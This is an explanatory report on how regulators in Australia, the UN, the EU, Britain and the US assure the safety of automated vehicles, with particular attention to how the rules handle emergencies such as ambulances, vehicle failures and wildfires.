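# Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles and Its Coverage of Emergencies

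## Automated driving and the basic terms of safety assurance

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for sustained periods without a person supervising it. The sensors, computers and software that do the driving make up the automated driving system, or ADS. Before a company puts such a vehicle on public roads, it has to show that the vehicle is safe enough, and someone has to judge the evidence. This whole process is called safety assurance. It starts during the design of the ADS and continues for as long as people use it. The newest rules come from the United Nations, whose vehicle-standards forum finished two texts on automated driving in 2026. UN News (2026) reported that once the texts take effect, manufacturers will have to run audited processes for managing safety, demonstrate that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring and reporting its performance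 after release.

### What an automated driving system does

Regulators divide a driver's work by time scale. The European Commission's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), classify functions that take milliseconds as "operational", such as steering to stay in a lane or braking for a sudden hazard. "Tactical" functions, such as choosing a lane, judging a gap or overtaking, take seconds. The "dynamic driving task" consists of the operational and tactical functions, together with watching the road and responding to what happens on it. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform the entire task on a sustained basis. The task doesn't include choosing the destination, so a passenger or dispatcher can decide where the car goes without becoming its driver.

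Driver assistance can look like automated driving to a passenger. Many cars now keep their lane and their distance from the vehicle ahead for long stretches of motorway. Under the UN rules for such systems (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), the driver must still supervise them and do the rest of the driving. The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, with driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. At Level 3, an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over, and at Level 5, the ADS can drive on any road at any time.

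Only an ADS may let the driver stop paying attention. The reason given in the UN text is that an ADS can "by definition" manage every situation one would reasonably expect in the conditions for which its maker designed it. Calling a product an ADS does not show that it can do this, so much of safety assurance consists of finding out whether it can.

A supervising driver also handles situations that the designers of an assistance system need not have anticipated, such as a mattress in the lane or a police officer waving cars onto the wrong side of the road. Without that driver, either the ADS or a remote human has to respond, or nobody does. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, point out that automated vehicles operate in a practically open world, so developers cannot foresee every scenario during design.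 Extra caution only partly makes up for this, because a vehicle that stops in every uncertain situation is of little use as transport. Designers therefore accept some risk in exchange for mobility.

Human drivers also often handle surprises badly, and the case for automation rests largely on the crashes their errors cause. Australia's National Transport Commission, in *Assuring the safety of automated vehicles* (2017), expected the risk from human error to fall but thought the risk from technical faults could rise. A vehicle's good record of avoiding the crashes that human error causes therefore does not show how well it will avoid those caused by technical faults.

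### Operational design domain, fallback and the stopped state

Makers design an ADS to drive only under certain conditions, such as particular kinds of road, speeds, weather and times of day, and sometimes only within one mapped area. These conditions are its operational design domain, or ODD. A robotaxi, for instance, carries passengers around part of a city with nobody in the driver's seat. Its ODD might cover the streets of a dozen districts at up to 60 km/h, by day and night, but not in snow. A motorway system is a feature in a private car, of the kind that UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping covers. Its ODD might cover motorways in decent weather, with someone awake in the driver's seat.

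The ODD describes the conditions a vehicle is designed to operate in, and the places where a company actually runs its vehicles may differ from them. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report by the engineering firm and its partners for the UK Department for Transport, therefore proposed a second description, the "target operating domain", which names the real routes. Under this proposal, a company that had tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not get approval for a route in Milton Keynes.

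An ODD can exclude snow or unmapped streets, but not an encounter with a fire engine or a passenger's heart attack, since either can occur on a clear day within the permitted area.

An ADS will also eventually meet a situation it cannot drive through, such as a sensor failure or fog that takes the vehicle outside its ODD. The response to that situation is called fallback, and the robotaxi and the motorway car differ in who performs it. *The road to autonomous vehicles* (2021), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, sets out international definitions in which a Level 3 system has a "fallback-ready user" (here, the fallback user). This person need not watch the road but must respond when the ADS signals for help, and then becomes the driver. The motorway car works this way. The robotaxi is a Level 4 vehicle, so its ADS must perform the fallback alone.

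It does so by bringing the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition (MRC), a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Older texts, including the European and Australian ones, use "minimal risk condition". The newer term is weaker, which seems right, since a car stopped in a live traffic lane is still a hazard. Under the EU regulation, a "remote intervention operator" may help the robotaxi from a distance. The operator can request a stop or, once the vehicle is stationary, confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes. After a fallback stop, the operator can also have the ADS move the vehicle to a better spot at no more than 6 km/h. Most regulators and companies would call this remote assistance, because the operator may not drive the vehicle.

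Regulators have disagreed about what should happen when a fallback user does not respond, perhaps because of sleep or illness. When Australia's National Transport Commission consulted on this in 2018, BMW told it that a Level 3 system might not be able to reach a safe stopped state in every circumstance, while the industry group ADVI wanted the ADS to stop safely whenever the driver failed to take over. In *Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* (2018), the Commission took a view closer to BMW's, that notifying the driver would most likely be enough at Level 3. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a page by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the UN has since sided with ADVI and requires the vehicle to bring itself to an MRC if the fallback user does not respond.

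### Assurance, testing, certification and liability

Testing, certification and assurance are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. HORIBA MIRA's report treats assurance as a cycle of six phases. First, the developer builds the system and gathers evidence. An authority then assesses the vehicle type and, in the third phase, its deployment in a particular place. In the last three phases, the companies collect data from vehicles in use, act on what they find, and manage later changes to the vehicle or the service.

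Testing supplies one kind of evidence within that cycle. The others are a definition of the vehicle and its operation, an analysis of what could go wrong, and proof that the company has sound safety processes. A written argument, the core of what engineers call a safety case, has to tie them together. A test result alone can mislead. If a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian who happens not to step into the road, there is no collision and a crude test would record a pass, although the same flaw could kill someone the next day. HORIBA MIRA therefore recommended recording such cases as failures. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the draft UN rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

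Certification is a formal declaration, made at one point in time, that a vehicle or system meets the rules. Countries differ over who makes it. Under type approval, a public authority approves a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. Under self-certification, the practice in US federal law, the manufacturer makes the declaration and the regulator acts afterwards if something is wrong. An operating permit is a further permission to run particular vehicles or a service in a particular place. Germany, for example, issues such permits for Level 4 systems. A certified robotaxi may therefore still have no right to carry passengers. EU type approval leaves member states free to regulate how automated vehicles operate in traffic, and electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) noted that the new UN regulation does not by itself admit driverless vehicles to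 any road.

Liability determines who is legally responsible for a crash and must pay for it. It gives companies a reason to be careful, but a court examines a single event after it happens, while assurance is meant to find dangers beforehand. Approval does not shift responsibility for safety either. Under the Australian plan, the government would confirm that a company had processes for finding and managing risks, but the manufacturer or other company behind the ADS would remain responsible for its safety.

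### The Australian "safety assurance system"

Safety engineers commonly use the term "safety assurance". The use of "safety assurance system" as the name of a government scheme for automated vehicles goes back to Australia's National Transport Commission, an independent statutory body that drafts transport reforms for ministers. In November 2016 the ministers agreed that the Commission should develop a national "performance-based assurance regime". The Commission hired the consultancy Nova Systems to set out options, published a discussion paper in June 2017 and received 28 submissions. Its November 2017 policy paper defined a safety assurance system as a regulatory mechanism for overseeing an automated vehicle's safety performance, to assure that it can operate safely on the road network. The detailed criteria followed a year later, and transport ministers endorsed the approach on 15 November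 2018, as the Office of Impact Analysis records in *Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems*.

Under the plan of 2018, a company that wanted to supply an ADS in Australia would file a Statement of Compliance on eleven criteria:

1. safe system design and validation processes, over the whole life of the ADS
2. operational design domain
3. human–machine interface, meaning how the ADS communicates with occupants and with people outside
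4. obeying the traffic laws that apply, including those that differ between states
5. dealing safely with police and other emergency services
6. reaching a minimal risk condition
7. on-road behavioural competency, which includes responses to unusual events
8. installation of system upgrades
9. verifying for the Australian road environment, down to local signs and wildlife
10. cybersecurity
11. education and training

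Three further obligations dealt with the aftermath of crashes and traffic offences: recording and sharing data, keeping a corporate presence in Australia, and meeting minimum financial requirements. The Commission called the scheme "mandatory self-certification". The label is a little confusing because, under the design ministers had agreed in 2017, a government authority would have to approve the statement before the ADS could go on sale.

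The 2017 paper had a shorter list. It included cybersecurity but not the minimal risk condition, and it mentioned emergency services only as "enforcement agencies" that might need data. Under the 2018 wording, an applicant had to demonstrate that police could find out whether the ADS was driving, and how the vehicle would interact safely with police, fire and ambulance services on the road and at the roadside. Some governments and a police agency had also wanted officers to be able to control vehicles directly, for instance to order a stop, but the requirement refers only generally to safe interaction. For the minimal risk condition, the applicant had to show how the ADS would detect that it could no longer operate safely, and what steps it would then take. For cybersecurity, the applicant had to show how it would reduce threats, detect intrusions and limit their consequences over the life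 of the ADS. The Commission suggested a manual override as one measure.

ADVI and a government agency asked for another criterion, on unforeseen dangerous situations. The Commission replied that on-road behavioural competency already covered these.

Whether the recommendation covered emergencies depends on whether requiring a procedure for them is enough. The criteria concern a company's processes, and the Commission did not envisage government running its own tests. None of the requirements on emergency services, stopping or cybersecurity contains a number or a pass mark. On the wording alone, an applicant could describe a sensible procedure for dealing with ambulances without showing how often its vehicles would get out of the way. The recommendation also covered safety only up to first supply. The Commission's own analysis had favoured an option with a continuing duty to keep the ADS safe,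 but the Commission left safety in service to further work.

### Two meanings of "safe"

The words "safety" and "risk" have no single meaning in this field. Nolte and colleagues distinguish absolute safety, which allows no risk, from relative safety, which allows a sufficiently low risk. Dictionary definitions tend towards the absolute notion, but engineers use the relative one and define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm.

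If a vehicle sometimes fails to brake for pedestrians, the probability of harm depends on how often the fault occurs, how much time the vehicle spends near pedestrians, and how often someone or something averts the collision at the last moment. The cause may be a broken component, but it may equally be a gap in the design while every component works as specified, or an attack from outside. Because risk depends on probability as well as severity, a kind of event that hardly ever occurs adds little to the total risk even if it is deadly, which people who think of safety as absolute will find hard to accept.

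Type-approval rules apply the relative notion through the term "unreasonable risk", but they use different benchmarks. Nolte and colleagues quote a definition that matches the approach of UN Regulation No. 157, under which risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". They attribute the same definition to the EU regulation, but the 2022 EU text refers only to "a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations" and does not specify how well the human drives. Ordinary traffic includes tired, distracted and drunk drivers, so an ADS that merely matched it would pose an unreasonable risk under the UN definition but not, on a literal reading, under the 2022 EU one.

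## What counts as an emergency, and what it means to cover one

In ordinary speech, an emergency is a situation in which someone has to act quickly to prevent harm. The European Commission's 2022 type-approval regulation similarly defines "emergency operation" as what an ADS does when events require prompt action to limit harm to health or property. A child in the road and a passenger's heart attack both meet that definition, but the car has to respond to them quite differently. Sorting emergencies by where the danger comes from is more useful, and gives five kinds.

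In a sudden traffic conflict, the vehicle will collide with something within seconds unless it brakes or steers away. For example, a child runs out from between parked cars, or a lorry loses its load. No remote assistant could react in time, so the ADS has to respond without help.

A failure of the vehicle or its support may be a faulty brake or a blinded sensor. It may also occur outside the car, in the mobile network or traffic lights that the ADS relies on.

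An external emergency is one in the world around the vehicle, such as an ambulance on a call, police working at a crash, or a fire or flood that has reached the road. The automated vehicle may be in no danger but can still do harm by being in the way. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI, 2020) identified seven common kinds of encounter between emergency crews and automated vehicles, partly through interviews with 79 experts from the police, fire and ambulance services. They include directing traffic and making roadside stops, but also handling vehicles that aren't driving, such as a parked driverless vehicle or a wreck with people trapped inside.

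In an occupant emergency, the danger is inside the vehicle. For example, a passenger may fall ill or threaten another passenger, even if the traffic outside is calm.

Deliberate interference means someone trying to stop, misuse or damage the vehicle, whether by hacking it or by standing in front of it. That person can learn how the vehicle responds and exploit that. If a car always stops for anyone in the road, a robber can stop it just by standing in its way.

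These kinds overlap. Someone who jams a data link causes a failure on purpose, and a wildfire can take down the phone masts that remote assistance needs.

### Nominal, critical and failure situations

The UN rules classify situations differently. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes guidance on an ADS's driving in nominal, critical and failure situations. The EU regulation uses the same three names and defines them. Nominal scenarios are reasonably foreseeable, non-critical interactions with other traffic. Critical scenarios lead to emergency operation. They involve "edge-cases", such as unexpected conditions of very low probability, or the system's insufficiencies in handling things like heavy rain, human behaviour or poor connectivity. In failure scenarios, a component of the ADS or the vehicle fails. The European Commission's *Commission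 Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 and rewrote several other definitions, but did not change these three.

A sudden traffic conflict, such as a child running into the road, belongs under "critical" because the EU performance requirements for critical scenarios include braking or swerving for an obstacle that suddenly appears. The category doesn't fit perfectly, since children run into roads too often for this to be an event of exceptionally low probability. A brake fault is clearly a failure scenario, but a traffic light outage isn't, because traffic lights are part of neither the ADS nor the vehicle.

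External emergencies mostly count as nominal driving. The EU list of things an ADS must respond to in nominal driving includes crashes, police officers and emergency vehicles. *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), a method for writing test scenarios from DGITM at France's transport ministry, also treats meetings with police and emergency vehicles as reasonably foreseeable situations that the system must know how to manage, rather than as hazards. This seems reasonable, because a robotaxi in a large city will often meet ambulances, but it puts an ambulance on an urgent call in the same category as an ordinary lane change. The classification also affects which rules apply. In the EU text, the duty to obey traffic rules falls under nominal driving. The part on critical scenarios, where the system is expected to steer evasively, does not mention road markings.

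Occupant emergencies do not fit neatly into the division, which covers traffic and machinery but not events in the cabin. The EU regulation deals with them under "human machine interaction", requiring that passengers be able to request a stop and get out once the vehicle is stationary. The DGITM method expressly excludes fires and conflicts between passengers.

Deliberate interference fits badly too. Hacking falls under separate cybersecurity rules. A person who blocks the road looks like any other pedestrian to the sensors, so the encounter is nominal until someone recognises the intent. The 2026 amendment does require a vehicle that is parking itself to go straight to its stopped state when it detects misuse. This is sensible in a car park at no more than 30 km/h, but on a dark street, stopping may be what the person blocking the road wants.

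### Whether stopping or obeying the rules helps

Safety requirements for automated vehicles rely heavily on two defaults, obeying the traffic rules and stopping when in trouble. For any emergency, one can therefore ask whether each default reduces the danger.

| Example | Kind of emergency | Does stopping reduce the danger? | Does obeying the traffic rules reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child runs out | Sudden traffic conflict | Yes, if the car can stop in time | Mostly. A low speed helps, but the only way to miss the child may be across a solid line |
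| Traffic lights are dead | Failure of support | Briefly. A car that waits for green blocks the junction | Yes, if the ADS knows the rule for unlit signals |
| An ambulance is behind, and the only way clear is through a red light | External emergency | No. The stopped car is the obstacle | It protects crossing traffic but delays the patient |
| A passenger is in cardiac arrest | Occupant emergency | Only if someone can get to the passenger there | Mostly. Speeding may save a little time and puts others at risk |
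| An attacker stands in front of the car | Deliberate interference | It protects the attacker and exposes the passenger | Not always. The escape may be backwards or over a kerb |
| Wildfire cuts off the road | External emergency | No, if the fire is approaching | Not always. The way out may be a forbidden U-turn |

Even for the child, "stopping" has to mean emergency braking, because a fallback stop is gentler. Under the EU regulation, the ADS should aim to slow at no more than 4 m/s² unless there is a severe failure. From 50 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² takes about 24 metres to stop. At 8 m/s², which a car can manage on a dry road, it takes about 12 metres.

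In the attacker case, the answers depend on whose danger one counts. The EU regulation forbids an ADS from valuing the lives of people outside the vehicle less than those of people inside, so driving at the attacker to save the passenger would be very hard to defend. Reversing away along a clear street harms nobody, even if a sign prohibits it.

The wildfire shows how a stopping rule can go wrong. An EU-approved vehicle must stop when it reaches the limits of its ODD, and thick smoke, like fog, can bring it to those limits. It must stop in "the safest possible place", which may be ten kilometres away if a fire is coming up the valley. But the only factors the regulation names for choosing that place are the surrounding traffic and the road infrastructure.

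### When a human driver may break a traffic rule

The law allows human drivers to depart from traffic rules in some circumstances, through exceptions written into the rules, police direction, and a general defence of necessity. Britain and Germany have all three but set different limits on them.

The written exceptions mainly benefit the emergency services. In Britain, an ambulance driver on a call may pass a red light if stopping would hinder the journey and passing endangers nobody. The driver in front of the ambulance has no such exception. Under the Highway Code, drivers should let emergency vehicles pass while complying with all traffic signs, so on a strict reading, the driver in the ambulance example has to wait for green. Under Section 38 of Germany's road traffic code, everyone else must clear the way at once when an emergency vehicle uses its blue lights and siren.

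Police officers can override the ordinary traffic rules in both Germany and England. Under section 36 of the German code, an officer's signals take precedence over all other rules, although the driver must still take care. In Johnson v Phillips (1975), the High Court held that an English constable may order a driver to break a traffic rule where this is reasonably necessary to protect life or property. The driver in that case had refused to reverse the wrong way along a one-way street to make room for ambulances.

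Necessity is a defence for cases that no exception covers. English courts call it "duress of circumstances" and allow it when a driver acts reasonably and proportionately to avoid death or serious injury. In R v Willer (1986), a man had driven onto the pavement to escape a gang that was threatening him and his passengers, and the Court of Appeal held that the jury should have been allowed to consider this defence. The German defence, in section 16 of the Act on Regulatory Offences, is wider because it also protects property. The driver must have had no other way to avert the danger, and the interest saved must substantially outweigh the one harmed. A driver who edges over a stop line to let an ambulance through has a good argument under section 16.

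### Whether an automated driving system may do the same

The texts on automated driving make much less allowance for emergencies, or at least do so less clearly. The EU regulation requires an ADS to comply with the traffic rules of the country in which it operates, and the clause contains no exception for emergencies. Arguably, national rules bring their own exceptions with them. This argument works for German police signals, which are part of the traffic code, but less well for necessity, a defence that a court applies to a person's conduct after the event. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, a law firm's summary of the UN regulation, likewise lists compliance with traffic rules alongside appropriate responses to critical situations, without ranking them.

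Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* treats a vehicle as travelling "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This statistical standard tolerates some rule-breaking but does not specify when breaking a rule would be right.

Germany has gone furthest towards an answer. Under section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, a vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law must stop. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a remote human "technical supervisor", who may approve it. This procedure would get a car out of many blocked streets. It would help less in the ambulance case, where any delay from the exchange matters, and not at all in the wildfire case if the network is down.

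Under the DGITM method, a response to police or an emergency vehicle may legitimately break a traffic rule, for example by crossing a continuous line, but the method does not specify when.

One argument for an explicit permission is that a competent and careful human driver would creep over the stop line for the ambulance once the junction was clear. An ADS that may never do so is worse in that situation than the driver it replaces, and the resulting delay falls on the patient, who had no say in it. Developers also have to program some response with or without such a permission. If the law set out the permitted departures, developers would have to show an approval authority what they had chosen, and the authority could object.

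The argument against is that necessity excuses one person for one act, whereas a permission for an ADS applies in advance to a whole fleet, in which every copy makes the same mistakes. Suppose that crossing is justified at one red light in 100,000, and that the ADS wrongly classifies it as justified at one in 10,000. Over a million red lights, it would cross 10 times with good reason and 100 times without. Other people rely on nobody crossing on red, and a prankster playing a recorded siren could increase the share of unjustified crossings.

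This objection is strong against driving straight through a junction, where one false alarm could kill someone, but much weaker against moving two metres past the stop line at walking pace with a clear view, where a mistake would do little harm. Permitting only particular low-risk manoeuvres therefore looks better than a general licence or a flat prohibition.

### Addressed, demonstrated and quantified

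People who say a safety regime "covers" an emergency may mean any of three things, and the example of the ambulance at the red light shows clearly how they differ.

An emergency is addressed if a rule or a required plan names it. The EU regulation lists emergency vehicles, so they are addressed. Companies that want to run pilots in Britain must likewise submit an incident management plan with protocols for several scenarios, according to the government's guidance *Interacting with self driving vehicles first responders*. But the EU regulation covers ambulances and the duty to obey traffic rules separately, and does not address the conflict between them, which is the hard part of the example.

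An emergency is demonstrated if evidence shows the vehicle handling examples of it. Testers can build such examples with the French method, which combines a road layout, an intended manoeuvre, a triggering event and conditions that obscure the view. For example, an ambulance could come up behind a car at a junction while a van hides the crossing traffic. The method does not describe the right response, so before calling the result a pass, someone has to decide whether the car should cross the line. Someone also has to decide how many variations are enough. For the UN guidance, the European Commission proposed judging coverage by four measures, none of which is a failure rate: operating environment, behavioural competency, type of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road. In a footnote recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission added that no single one of these can robustly document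 coverage.

An emergency is quantified if the evidence puts an upper limit on how often the vehicle fails, with a stated level of confidence. If the car handled 300 representative ambulance encounters without a failure, one could say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of such encounters. A car that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 in a row only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Runs at one junction on a dry afternoon would not support the claim, even if there were 300 of them, because they would not be representative.

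The count also depends on what people record as a failure. The standards body SAE observed in *ADS* (2026), its proposal on the UN reporting rules, that manufacturers need not report a vehicle that reaches its stopped state in an unsafe place, a notion the UN text does not define. A car that abandons its trip and stops in the ambulance's path might therefore never be counted as a failure.

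## How governments approve automated vehicles

Countries differ in who decides what counts as a failure and whether a company's evidence is good enough. The EU, Japan and China require type approval. The United States relies on self-certification at the federal level, and the states decide whether a vehicle may drive with nobody at the wheel. The two UN texts of 2026 are intended to work with both systems.

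### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted both texts on 24 June 2026. Their technical requirements are largely the same, but there are two texts because there are two treaties.

Under the 1958 Agreement, whose parties include the EU, Japan, South Korea and the UK, countries recognise each other's approvals. For example, Japan must accept a German authority's approval of an ADS under Regulation 185 if Japan also applies that regulation. The 1998 Agreement includes the United States, China and Canada, but it has no mutual recognition. A law firm's overview, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), calls the agreement's Global Technical Regulations (GTRs) "non-binding templates". Parties still have a small obligation, which the US vehicle safety regulator,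 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Each party should start its own process for bringing all or part of the GTR into national law, and a party that finds it cannot do so gives WP.29 the reason in writing. The United States voted for GTR 26, but the vote did not change US law.

Under Regulation 185, the authority assesses the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. It reviews the manufacturer's processes for managing safety, called its safety management system (SMS), and its safety case, which must show that the ADS drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and tests on public roads, and the simulation tools must meet credibility criteria. Monitoring and reporting continue after release. The regulation covers Level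 3 and above in cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheeled vehicles. GTR 26 has the same main parts but lets each country choose who does the review.

A conventional vehicle regulation sets a test and a limit, such as the distance within which a car braking from a given speed must stop. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's commentary, notes that the GTR contains no single "bright-line" measure of this kind. One measured stop from 100 km/h is good evidence of how the brakes will work tomorrow, but an ADS's handling of one pedestrian is poor evidence of how it will treat the next, who may be pushing a bicycle or wearing black. Developers who know a test in advance can also tune the system to it, and a fixed course that suits a motorway car makes little sense for a robotaxi that never leaves the city centre. In 2022, the European Commission had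 already given the complexity of these systems as its reason for supplementing tests with the manufacturer's documentation.

Relying on safety cases probably also made the negotiations easier. A manufacturer can submit a safety case to an approval authority or, under self-certification, write one and keep it ready for the regulator. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturers' association OICA welcomed the outcome in March 2026 because it bridged the two agreements and their different certification regimes.

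The drawback is that approval depends more on judgement, and two authorities may judge the same safety case differently. Under mutual recognition, a lenient authority's approval also counts in stricter countries. A manufacturer that expects difficulty getting approval in one country therefore has some reason to apply in another. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive another country's approval. The UK's representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval.

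### Entry into force, guidance and the second phase

Regulation 185 was not yet in force at the end of 2026, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had projected entry into force roughly a month after the June vote. Under the 1958 Agreement, the vote is followed by a six-month period for objections, which began when the United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. This fits the January target reported in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A party that objects, or that announces it will not apply the regulation yet, is not bound by it. GTR 26 needed no such waiting period because the vote itself established it.

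Government and industry experts have been writing a guidance and interpretation document to make the authorities' judgements more consistent. It explains what the requirements mean for particular vehicles and what evidence would meet them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that in May 2026 some countries wanted the document finished early, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The experts dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes at a meeting in Brussels in July. GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, then sent the document to WP.29 for consideration in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. If both dates hold, Regulation 185 will be in force for some weeks before its guidance is final, so an authority that receives an application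 in February will have to work from a draft.

The drafters also left a good deal of work for a second phase. GRVA adopted the terms of reference for that phase in September 2026, and the new working group scheduled its first meeting for 7–11 December in The Hague. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. The group decides by consensus, so one unwilling country can hold up a change. Authorities and companies can also compare how they apply the rules in a separate series of workshops, which began on 15 October 2026 and can run until November 2028.

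The list of work items, published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), shows where the drafters thought the first version incomplete. It includes emergency vehicles, "road safety agents" (police and others who direct traffic), remote assistance, loss of connectivity and the stopped state itself. Several items affect the approval process:

- The UK found requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessment, as well as assessment provisions that match no requirement. In the first case, an authority knows what the vehicle must do but has no instructions for checking it.
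- Japan proposed studying "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Such a model can respond flexibly, but an assessor can see little of how it reaches a decision, and an investigator may be unable to reproduce a failure.
- The UK and its vehicle certification agency considered approving an ADS separately from the car. A supplier could then have its system audited once and sell it to several carmakers. They saw a risk that legal responsibility would become unclear and that suppliers would withhold information from the carmaker.

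None of this makes the first version of the regulations useless, but it supports the view of the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes the regulations as the beginning of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

### The European Union

The EU introduced its own approval rules for driverless vehicles without waiting for the UN. Manufacturers have been able to get these vehicles approved under Regulation 2022/1426 since 2022. The regulation's current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

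The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one member state before putting the vehicle on sale. The authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses the ADS. The application must describe the ODD, explain how the manufacturer selected its nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and give the acceptance criteria and the results. It must also include the manufacturer's statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. The authority then judges whether the safety concept deals with the relevant scenarios and whether the results, especially those from simulation, are credible.

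The European Commission's regulation, as adopted in 2022, covers vehicles that work within a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves in a predefined car park. A vehicle with a driver's seat may switch between manual and automated driving only when it is standing still. The regulation therefore does not cover a private car that drives itself along the motorway and hands over to its owner at the exit. The EU covers the Level 3 version of that car through UN Regulation No. 157 instead. When the Commission adopted the regulation, EU approval of the whole vehicle was also possible only for small series, at most 1,500 passenger cars of one type a year. The Commission had planned rules for unlimited series by July 2024 but missed that date.

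Regulation 185 would cover most of these cases in one text. EU law can incorporate a UN regulation either as a requirement for approval or as an alternative to the EU's own rules (European Commission, 2025). If Regulation 185 becomes an alternative, a robotaxi company will be able to choose between the two routes. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to incorporate the regulation shortly after its adoption.

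Member states still control the operation of these vehicles after type approval, and they do not have to designate any area for them. In Germany, the state authorities approve each operating area.

### Great Britain

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle still needs ordinary type approval, for which the UK can use Regulation 185 as a party to the 1958 Agreement. The Secretary of State for Transport then decides whether to authorise the vehicle as self-driving, based on whether it can travel safely and legally in stated places and circumstances without anyone monitoring it. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives and show that it has the money and competence to do so. If the vehicle carries no one who could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys.

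Most of this system did not yet exist in 2026. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths, wrote in July that the secondary legislation and guidance on type approval, authorisation, operator licensing and in-use monitoring still had to be developed. In June 2025 the government had announced plans to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

In the same announcement, the government brought forward the Act's permits for automated passenger services so that companies could run small pilots from spring 2026. A permit lets a company carry paying passengers without complying with taxi, private hire or bus law. The national government grants it, but if the service resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority must consent, which in London means Transport for London. The vehicle does not need to have been authorised, because the Act allows permits for trials. The first paying passengers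 can therefore ride before anyone has applied the Act's main safety test to the car, and the government must instead judge the car's safety from the evidence in the permit application.

### The United States

US manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can force a recall if a vehicle is defective. None of these standards yet covers how an ADS drives. A company can therefore fit its ADS to a conventional car, certify the brakes, lights and seat belts, and meet every federal standard even if the ADS drives badly.

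Several of the standards assume a human driver, so the maker of a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals must ask NHTSA for an exemption before selling or commercially deploying it. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency publishes the application, invites comments, and may grant the exemption only if it is in the public interest and rests on one of four legal grounds. One ground is that the vehicle is, overall, at least as safe as vehicles that meet the standards.

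NHTSA concluded that this process was too slow for automated vehicles, whose software and operating areas keep changing. Since June 2025 it has combined an exemption with an "operational authorization", in effect a federal operating permit, which it can widen or narrow later. The first authorization might allow a small, slow service in one district, and the next a larger one. Research and demonstration vehicles have a separate, quicker route, through which NHTSA exempted more than 460 imported vehicles from 2016 to 2025. In April 2025 it opened this route to vehicles built in the United States, as part of its new framework for automated vehicles.

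Federal review of a robotaxi before its release depends mainly on whether it has a steering wheel, which has little to do with how well it drives. In 2026, NHTSA proposed changes to the standards on gear displays, windscreen wipers, demisting, tyre labels and brakes so that vehicles without manual controls can comply without an exemption. These changes are sensible in themselves, since a vehicle without a driver doesn't need wipers to keep a driver's view clear. But if NHTSA completes them before it has a standard for how well automated vehicles drive, a purpose-built robotaxi could reach the market without any prior federal review.

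Work on such a standard began on 10 March 2026. By law, the standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms, with test procedures that let a manufacturer make sure beforehand that its vehicle complies. These requirements are difficult to reconcile with GTR 26, because whether a safety case is convincing is a matter of judgement, and it is hard to see how a manufacturer could certify in objective terms that its own case is convincing. NHTSA could require a company to have a safety case and an SMS, or it could write fixed driving tests of the kind the UN drafters avoided.

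Meanwhile, NHTSA is rewriting its 2017 guidance for companies, which will remain voluntary. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket, a public file for comments, titled *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. Comments close on 31 July 2027 unless NHTSA extends the period. The agency intends to publish drafts chapter by chapter and combine them at the end. The possible chapters it listed for its UN colleagues in October include emergency responder interactions, the safety case, remote assistance, driverless deployment and behaviour after a crash.

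### California and Texas

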